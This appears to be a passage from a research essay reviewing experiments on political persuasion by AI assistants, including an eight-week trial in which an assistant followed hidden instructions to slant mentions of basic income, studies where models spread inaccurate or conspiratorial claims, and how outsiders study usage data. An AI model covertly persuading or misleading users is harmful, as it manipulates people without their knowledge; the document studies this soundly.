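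Conversations would complicate this. If the extension changes a reply, the assistant still has the original, and the user may ask about a sentence the assistant never wrote. Researchers could instead have the extension add an instruction to the user's message, so that the assistant writes the altered reply. Either way, the extension has to read what people tell an assistant, which may include health or money problems. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) documents an extension that posed as a product of Perplexity, an AI search company, and captured people's questions before forwarding them to the real service. A research extension would handle the same kind of data, though with consent, so companies would have both security and commercial reasons to block it.

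Paying people to change a setting would be simpler. Some assistants let users turn off memory of past conversations or write standing instructions for how the assistant should reply, and researchers could randomly assign these settings. They could also pay people to switch to a rival assistant. But participants would know what they had changed and might guess the study's purpose.

Neither method would let outsiders change how a company trains its model or see the company's logs. A browser extension would also miss conversations in phone apps. Researchers who want full control can build their own assistant, for instance with the software described in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), but then they have to persuade people to use it.

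## How much do AI assistants change views in experiments and in ordinary use?

In the experiment mentioned earlier, eight weeks of covert persuasion by an AI assistant barely changed people's political views. This is surprising because in survey experiments, AI models often change people's minds within ten minutes.

### Conversations meant to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these survey experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statement again. In the treatment groups, the researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position.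 The study covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

In the average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the answers had an SD of 25 points, as in the road-charge example, this would be a little under 0.4 SD. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

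The researchers also tested what made the models persuasive. They tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values, and found that supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

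Training made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe were the same size differed by 3.5 points. A company could therefore make its assistant noticeably more persuasive in a routine update, possibly without meaning to.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The effect would be 15.9 points, and the model would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. This comes to

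22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation,

compared with about 0.9 in the average condition (5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate).

A model seems to persuade by making many relevant claims, and it makes more mistakes when pushed to produce more. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. People could still come away with several new false beliefs as well as a changed attitude.

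### Candidates in real elections

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

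Reports differ on the size of the effect. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) gives a shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the model moved people "on the order of a couple of percentage points". The two figures may describe different voters, since PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that the models were especially good at softening people's views of the candidate they opposed. Rand said this was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. About a third of the effect remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

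The effects were larger in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and largest among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. People had probably heard less about psychedelics than about Trump and so were more likely to change their minds.

Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom first read a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present evidence selectively. Those who read the warning changed their views 48% less than those who did not. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable further difference. A survey experiment that tells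 participants its purpose could therefore understate how much the same conversation would change the views of someone who did not suspect the model of trying to persuade them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour too, which might not follow from a change of attitude. Its experiments included a petition.

### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

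AI models can also change beliefs that people have held for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo respond to each person with evidence about their theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a similar result for new conspiracy theories. The experiment involved 789 Americans in the days after a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a language model about these beliefs reduced them by 0.38 SD compared with control groups that discussed something else with the model or read a fact sheet.

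The AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomised trials, has pooled nine trials on conspiracy theories. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite its November 2026 report for an average reduction in belief of 0.45 SD. Hackenburg and Tappin are two of the review's three authors, and Rand is an author of both the first conspiracy trial and the Lin study. Much of the evidence on AI persuasion therefore comes from a small circle of researchers. Trials by unconnected teams would strengthen it, although Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data and code for anyone to check.

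These trials measure what a model can do when told to correct a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a model can also instill false beliefs when told to.

It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered voters AI-written material about false election rumours shortly before the 2024 US election, either as an article or through a chatbot. Both formats reduced confidence in the rumours, including in a follow-up after the election, and the articles did about as well as the chatbot. However, only 10% of participants were assigned to articles, so the study could have missed a small difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that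 interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Linegar and colleagues gave the chatbot and the articles the same information, but Hackenburg's models could include more claims in nine minutes of conversation than in 200 words. The two results are consistent if conversations persuade partly because they contain more information.

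### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

Most people who ask an assistant about politics want information, and nobody has told the assistant to persuade them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of use in the UK. They randomly assigned 1,147 people to research political topics with either an AI model or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) and rated true and false statements about all four before and after.

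Researching a topic made people believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount whether they used AI or search. The researchers estimate the improvement at 0.26 in their statistical model, and the difference between AI and search at 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. AI could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The interval extends beyond both ends of the range of differences that the researchers had defined in advance as too small to matter, so "as effectively" in the paper's title is a little too strong. AI users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

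Researching the topics made people's political views more progressive, to a similar extent whether they used an AI assistant or search. A study that reported only the difference between the two groups would have missed this shift.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on people's beliefs. These results may differ from those of the persuasion experiments because the studies measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement towards the model's side, while Luettgau and colleagues mainly measured whether beliefs became more accurate. A model that argues for a random side may push some people towards the truth and others away from it. Luettgau and colleagues' participants were also looking up facts, so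 they may have paid less attention to the model's opinions.

The study tested Claude and models from OpenAI and Mistral, and one of its authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The sessions were short, and the models had no web access. Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the gap between AI assistants and search engines has probably narrowed since the study.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to judge whether shifts like these are desirable. It compares how people's views change after they discuss a policy with an AI model to how views change in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue in depth with one another. Its control group talked to the model about travel. Half of the policy topics concerned AI chatbots, and simply using one might change a person's opinion of them.

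An assistant might also influence whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated political statements on a five-point scale and then saw other participants' ratings and reasons. In the treatment group, an AI model that had the correct answer replaced one of the three other participants. People moved 0.35 points closer to the truth with the model and 0.10 points without it. About 70% chose to follow the model at least once.

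People in the treatment group also seemed to follow more accurate humans, but the method could have produced some of this difference. To make the groups comparable, the researchers left out the most accurate account that each person followed. This removed the model for people who followed it, but removed the most accurate human for people in the control group. Suppose someone in the control group follows three people whose errors are 0, 2 and 4 points. The average error is 2, but leaving out the most accurate person raises it to 3. Someone in the treatment group who follows the model and two typical people from the same pool keeps both people, with an average error of about 2. The treatment group would then seem to follow more accurate humans even though its members had chosen no better. The reported average errors were 1.55 for the treatment group and 2.02 for the control group, so this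 effect could account for much of the difference.

### The cost of starting a conversation

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. A political campaign would first have to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message before they can accept it.

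Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with ordinary campaign material. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either talked to a chatbot running on Claude, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition at state colleges. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer model and real campaign ads on three issues. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the ads.

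For the first step, the researchers tried to recruit people in three ways and recorded the cost. They assumed that each conversation would produce a lasting gain of 5 percentage points, as in the first experiment, so one extra supporter would require 20 conversations.

| Method of recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms, without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
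| Ads on Meta's platforms, offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading someone with video ads at $100, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But this figure depends heavily on one assumption. People pay less attention to an ad on YouTube than to one in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. At $50 per 1,000 views, each view costs 5 cents, and the cost per extra supporter is

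$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

With the experts' median answer, it is

$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) = about $7.

The researchers did not make this reduction for chatbots, which they acknowledge may overstate the chatbots' effect. Under the median assumption, ads cost at most a sixth as much as any of the three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

It is also hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing such an ad to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes. They conclude that chatbots do not currently seem much more dangerous than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as more people use chatbots.

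These costs apply to a campaign that has to find people and start a conversation. A company with a popular assistant already has the users, so it only needs an opportunity to raise the subject.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what such a company could do. Kalla is also one of Chen's co-authors. The researchers emailed about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They built their own assistant, which could search the web, make images and talk, on a computer or a phone. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Participants who already used another assistant could import their preferences from it.

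The researchers had participants spend the first four weeks using the assistant for paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it and trust it. They then randomly assigned the 3,160 sufficiently active participants to one of three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
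| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view when the subject fitted | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unaltered | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unaltered | Argued directly against their view |

The subject was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The researchers expected this topic to favour covert persuasion because few Americans have firm views about it and it can come up naturally when people ask about jobs, money or the effects of AI. In the covert group, the assistant had hidden instructions to mention basic income briefly where it fitted the conversation, and to argue for the side the user did not hold.

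In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income before and after the conversation shown in the table. The first set of answers measured the effect of the eight weeks, and the second measured the effect of the open conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the assistant's side (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). One conversation with open persuasion moved people 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). In a vote on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

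The covert effect is barely significant under the one-sided test the researchers had registered, which detects only movement towards the assistant's side. An ordinary two-sided test would have put it right on the borderline. The estimate of 1 percentage point is not significant, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks, each with a single question about basic income, showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

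### Why the covert effect was so small

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income, and did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention.

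Some of these mentions were too balanced to count as arguments for the assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had met at least one real argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by this figure gives the complier effect:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 SD.

(Velez and colleagues report 0.068 because they use unrounded numbers.) If the more balanced mentions also changed some minds, the true effect of an argument would be smaller.

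The arithmetic also shows that rarity is only part of the explanation. Suppose that meeting these brief arguments had affected people as much as the open conversation. The covert group would then have moved by

0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 SD.

Rarity halves the expected effect, from 0.36 to 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, and even the top of its confidence interval is far below 0.18, so something else must reduce the effect by another factor of about five.

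One likely reason is that the mentions were so brief. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Having more covert conversations didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income could come up. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

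The models could persuade people. In a trial before launch, one open conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the covert group might have last seen an argument about basic income weeks before the survey. In Hackenburg's experiments, about 40% of the effect was left after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, the expected result for the covert group would be

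0.36 × 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.07 SD.

This is about twice the actual effect and roughly at the top of its confidence interval. On this assumption, the brief mentions were perhaps half as persuasive as an open conversation, rather than a fifth. The assumption probably allows for too much fading, because nearly half of the people who saw a mention first saw one in the last three weeks. But Velez and colleagues found signs of fading in their own data. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure. This evidence is only suggestive, because these people were not a random group.

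The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap between the two effects is therefore between a fresh impression and an older one, and it might have been much narrower a month later.

### How far the result applies

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the features added midway encouraged them to talk about the economy. Both probably gave the assistant more openings than it would have in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues estimate that without the new features, it would have taken another 11 weeks for the same number of people to see a mention. All three groups received the features, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the experiment measured use that was partly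 prompted by the payment and the features. Payment may also have weakened the assistant's effect, because people who need a tenth conversation to earn their $4 may not read the answer closely.

The experiment also covered only one policy, basic income. The researchers expect covert persuasion to be even weaker on issues such as abortion, on which most people have already made up their minds. The assistant in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a company with a cause would push everyone the same way. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards basic income, while supporters moved only 0.022 SD away from it. This may be because arguments in favour were easier for the assistant to work in.

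The control group also used an assistant, so the experiment measured the effect of one hidden instruction. Any effect of using an assistant at all would be the same in every group, so the comparison would not show whether, for example, DeepSeek's ordinary answers about the economy made people more favourable to basic income. Luettgau and colleagues found that research with either AI or a search engine moved people's views in a progressive direction, which suggests that such effects are possible.

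The volunteers were also unusual. Fewer than one in 1,500 of the people invited ended up in the experiment, and those who did were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general. They had read on the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary, as the warning did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. But they read the form weeks before the covert persuasion began, so the effect of reading it may have worn off.

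Velez and colleagues list six departures from their registered plan. They ran one check only after seeing preliminary results, but it used conversation records, not people's opinions. None of the departures explains the difference between 0.034 and 0.36.

### How worrying is covert persuasion?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to bring up politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the attempt easier to notice. Covert persuasion also appears in the assistant's replies, so outsiders could look for it by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

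The researchers also argue that manipulation could drive away a company's customers. People in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the other groups did, and the number of messages they sent did not detectably differ. They were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show whether real customers would leave.

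An earlier experiment on the same platform gives more reason for concern. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers randomly assigned the 4,423 people who had enrolled to one of two versions of the assistant. Hidden instructions on social media and mental health had one version emphasise the benefits and the other give a balanced answer. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on basic income. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks and almost nothing after nine. The effect on one factual belief lasted longer. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

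The researchers did not preregister this experiment, but it suggests that an assistant can covertly persuade people when they are already discussing the subject with it. In the basic-income study, the assistant usually had to fit an argument into a conversation about something else. A voter who asks an assistant to compare two candidates has already raised the subject, so the assistant could slant its whole reply.

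Such conversations made up only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The share of people who have them can be much larger, since someone who uses an assistant every day may ask it about an election only once. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK's 2024 election and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used an AI chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote.

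The researchers used a restrained written instruction, but a determined company could also go further by training the model itself to be more persuasive or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would give outsiders more chances to detect it. It would also give the assistant many more opportunities to influence users than it had in the study, where basic income came up in 3.4% of conversations.

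## What can outside researchers see of how people use AI assistants?

To work out how much an assistant changes beliefs in everyday use, researchers need to know how many people discuss a subject with it and what it tells them. The road-charge example assumed both. For real assistants, the companies hold this information. Outsiders can see parts of the companies' records, or similar data, in five ways.

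| Route | What researchers get | Who decides on access | Can they compare it with what users believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Totals and percentages | The company | No |
| Company research programmes | Summary answers to the researchers' own questions | The company | Not in Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
| Joint trials | Data on volunteers' conversations | The company and the volunteers | Yes, through surveys |
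| Public or donated conversations | The full text | The users | Only if donors also answer surveys |
| EU law | Non-public data needed to study risks to society | A regulator | Only if users agree to a survey |

### How often people discuss politics with Claude

Most of the published figures on political use concern Claude. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), a post in the newsletter Free Systems, analyses the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset. Anthropic samples conversations, uses software to label the main topic of each, and publishes each topic's share by month and US state, leaving out results based on too few conversations. In its June 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) also labelled what each conversation produced, such as a document or an explanation.

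In April and May 2026, politics and public records were the main topic of about 0.5% of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation and more than a fifth an analysis or summary, while only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. People were mostly asking for information, but the replies could still have influenced them, since an explanation can be slanted.

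Some states held primary elections in May and others voted later, which created a natural experiment. In eight states with May primaries, the political share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. From this comparison, the post estimates that primaries raised the share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

Eight states is a small number, so the post repeats the calculation for 210 topics to see how often such a rise appears by chance. Only two topics rose more than politics. If primaries had no effect, and politics was as likely as any other topic to land anywhere in the ranking, the chance of a place in the top three would be

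3 ÷ 210 = 0.014.

The true rise was probably larger, because people in the eight states were already searching Google for "primary election" more often in April. The experiment shows that elections lead people to ask Claude about politics, but not how Claude's answers affect their votes.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures under broader and narrower definitions, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. Velez and colleagues place that week in late September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. For comparison, Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* covers all the company's products in the previous US election year.

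| Period | What Anthropic or Free Systems counted | Share of conversations or use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Election-related use, all products | Under 0.5%, rising to just over 1% shortly before the election |
| April and May 2026 | Politics or public records as the main topic, US | About 0.5% |
| One week in autumn 2026 | Anything touching on politics, public policy or social issues, US | 5.75% |
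| Same week | Elections or voting specifically, US | 0.51% |
| Same week | Requests for whom or what to vote for, US | 0.01% |
| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined, US | About 10% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting specifically, US | Over 5% |

Within the same week, the broad definition gives 5.75% and the narrow one 0.51%, an elevenfold difference. The broad figure includes academic research on public policy and people navigating government services. A critic of Anthropic could accurately quote the higher figure, and the company could accurately quote the lower one. The narrow figure happens to match the one from the spring, but it covers only elections, while the spring figure covers politics in general.

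The smallest figures are based on very few conversations. If all 250,000 conversations came from the United States, 0.01% is about 25 requests for voting advice. Chance would typically make such a count vary by about √25, or 5, so the underlying number could plausibly be from 15 to 35.

Free Systems had forecast that politics would make up about 0.7% of conversations in November. On Election Day, conversations about elections alone made up more than seven times that share, though usage that day would naturally be higher than the monthly average. The timing matters because persuasion fades. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, over half of the effect had gone after a month, but the effect of a conversation on the way to the polling station has almost no time to fade before the person votes.

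Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding, according to Anthropic. Voters hear little about these contests from other sources, so a slanted answer could have more influence than in a presidential race.

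### Why a share of conversations is not a share of people

The share of conversations about politics that a company publishes doesn't show what share of users discuss politics. Suppose 1,000 people each have 40 conversations with an assistant in a month, and 0.5% of these 40,000 conversations, or 200, are about politics. If 200 people had one each, 20% of users discussed politics that month, but if ten people had 20 each, only 1% did.

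The difference matters for estimates of influence. Suppose that one such conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points and that further ones add nothing. If 20% of users had one, the average user moved by 2 points. If only 1% did, the average user moved by 0.1 points. Someone who mistook the share of conversations for a share of people would calculate

10 points × 0.005 = 0.05 points,

which is too low in both cases.

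Heavy users make a topic's share of conversations an even worse guide to how many people ask about it. Suppose nine voters each have ten conversations, one of them about an election, and a programmer has 910 conversations about code. Elections account for nine of the 1,000 conversations, or 0.9%, yet 90% of the people asked about one. If the programmer starts using the assistant twice as much, the election share nearly halves, even though the voters haven't changed how they use it.

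This may help explain why surveys give much higher figures. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that as many as 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for election information in 2024. That estimate counts people over a whole campaign and relies on what they remember and are willing to report.

A company could estimate and publish the share of its users who discuss politics by sampling accounts instead of conversations and counting those with at least one political conversation in, say, three months. The result would still be approximate, since some people share an account and others use several assistants.

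### How Anthropic's pilot worked

When an AI company publishes usage figures, it chooses which questions to study. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose their own questions, in what it believes were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure.

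The partners were two university groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and the non-profit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to test a new procedure, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted researchers it didn't know or known critics.

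The partners used Anthropic Insights, the tool that the company's own staff use to study conversations without reading them. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant ever disagrees with the user, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. Software groups similar answers to open-ended questions, and Claude writes a description of each group. For multiple-choice questions, the tool counts the answers. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.

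The work began in February 2026. Each partner submitted a proposal with its questions, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put those questions in a form the tool could handle. Anthropic also checked the proposals for legal risk, but says it did not steer the questions towards findings favorable to the company.

The partners then tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. They could revise the questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them.

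Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May for each study. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai app, while METR studied Claude Code, a tool for programmers. The samples covered only people on consumer plans, so they left out business customers. A new Claude model was released during METR's sample period, so METR could compare use before and after the release.

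Anthropic's staff reviewed every group description before the partners received the results. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the partners why. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. Losing those descriptions would matter little for most research on beliefs, but it would matter more for a study of how people get an assistant to write propaganda it is supposed to refuse.

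The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and send in a first write-up. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review their work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the partners were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

The fourth ground has no equivalent in the 2020 election study, where Meta could ask for changes only to protect personal or confidential information. It is useful because outsiders can easily misunderstand a tool they have never run, and Anthropic asked for corrections to descriptions of how Anthropic Insights works. But a company could also call an unwelcome interpretation inaccurate, and the partners could not settle the dispute by checking the conversations.

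For a privacy audit, Anthropic gave the results to a team at Imperial College London that specialises in finding weaknesses in anonymised data. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. It identified none, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group of conversations.

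Reporting only topics that reach a minimum number of conversations will protect privacy but hide rarer subjects. If 0.5% of 250,000 conversations are about politics, a study has 1,250 political conversations. Across 25 issues, that averages 50 per issue, so a minimum above 50 could remove many of the issues.

Anthropic has published the aggregated results that the partners received, so others can reanalyse them. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

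### The Oxford question

Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it "strongly suspected" that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions, according to a footnote in the appendix. The footnote does not give the question.

Such an error is easy to make because Claude answers every question about every conversation, even when the conversation contains no relevant information. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, since they seem to prefer sitting down. Thousands of guesses like this would then form neat categories with confident descriptions.

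A similar question about beliefs could go badly wrong. Suppose a researcher asks whether the user changed their mind about a political issue, and this really happened in 200 of the 250,000 conversations. Claude correctly spots 90% of these, or 180, and wrongly reports a change in just 1% of the others. The results will include

0.01 × 249,800 = 2,498 false reports,

so only about 7% of the reported changes will be real.

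Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude answer "not applicable", or to select the relevant conversations before asking. Selecting them first greatly reduces false reports in this example. If the researcher gives Claude only the 1,250 political conversations and it makes errors at the same rates, it will produce about ten false reports alongside the 180 correct ones.

A researcher would normally discover the mistake by reading some of the conversations. That was impossible in the pilot because neither the partners nor Anthropic's own researchers see the conversations behind the results. Anthropic's staff usually deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks, but the partners could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

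Some questions that worked well in the trial runs on WildChat, which were meant to fill the gap, gave misleading categories on real Claude data. Casual and creative conversations are also more common on WildChat than on Claude.

Claude's descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems. Claude is instructed to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and can end up calling ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". When Anthropic first checked the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group, but that check covered only conversation topics. Anthropic has not validated the tool in the same way for questions about how Claude behaves or how users feel, which are closer to what researchers studying influence would ask.

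Anthropic was probably right to remove the Oxford answers, and it disclosed the removal. But the company under study decided that the result was an error, and outsiders cannot confirm that decision. The same procedure could remove an accurate but embarrassing result without outsiders being able to tell the difference.

### Why the pilot could not measure changes in belief

People rarely state their beliefs at both the start and end of a conversation. A user who writes "good point" may be persuaded or just polite. Researchers normally measure changes in belief by asking people directly before and after, but the pilot had no link between conversations and survey answers.

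It could not follow people over time either. Each study used its own random sample of conversations, and Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy safeguards if it supported research that tracked users. If someone asked about vaccine safety in April and came back with a different view in May, the two conversations would not be linked, even if both were sampled.

There was also no randomly assigned comparison group. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may have made users more positive, or positive users may have drawn warmer responses. A comparison before and after a new model, like METR's, comes closer to an experiment. It could show that Claude's answers to questions about immigration had changed, but not whether its users' views had.

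The pilot's method can still provide part of what a study of beliefs needs. Researchers could use it to estimate how often a subject comes up, whether the user or Claude raises it, and how often Claude challenges a false claim. They could then use those estimates to design an experiment around conversations people already have, rather than ones they would have only if paid.

### OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab

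A company and outside researchers have already linked an assistant's usage data to surveys. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial on chatbot use and well-being. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations, non-personal ones, or conversations about anything they liked. Participants answered survey questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Because the participants had consented, the researchers could compare each person's answers with their use of ChatGPT over the month.

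People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and this result attracted the most attention. But the researchers had not randomised how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also could not show what would have happened without it.

In a parallel study, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and compared their answers with their conversations, which software analysed without anyone reading them. A company can therefore link what users think to what they discuss while keeping the text private, and it could ask about political beliefs in the same way.

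A trial of beliefs would have to be much larger. With 981 people split evenly between three versions, each version has 327 users. Before any adjustment for people's earlier answers, the minimum detectable effect between two versions is

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 327) = 0.22 SD.

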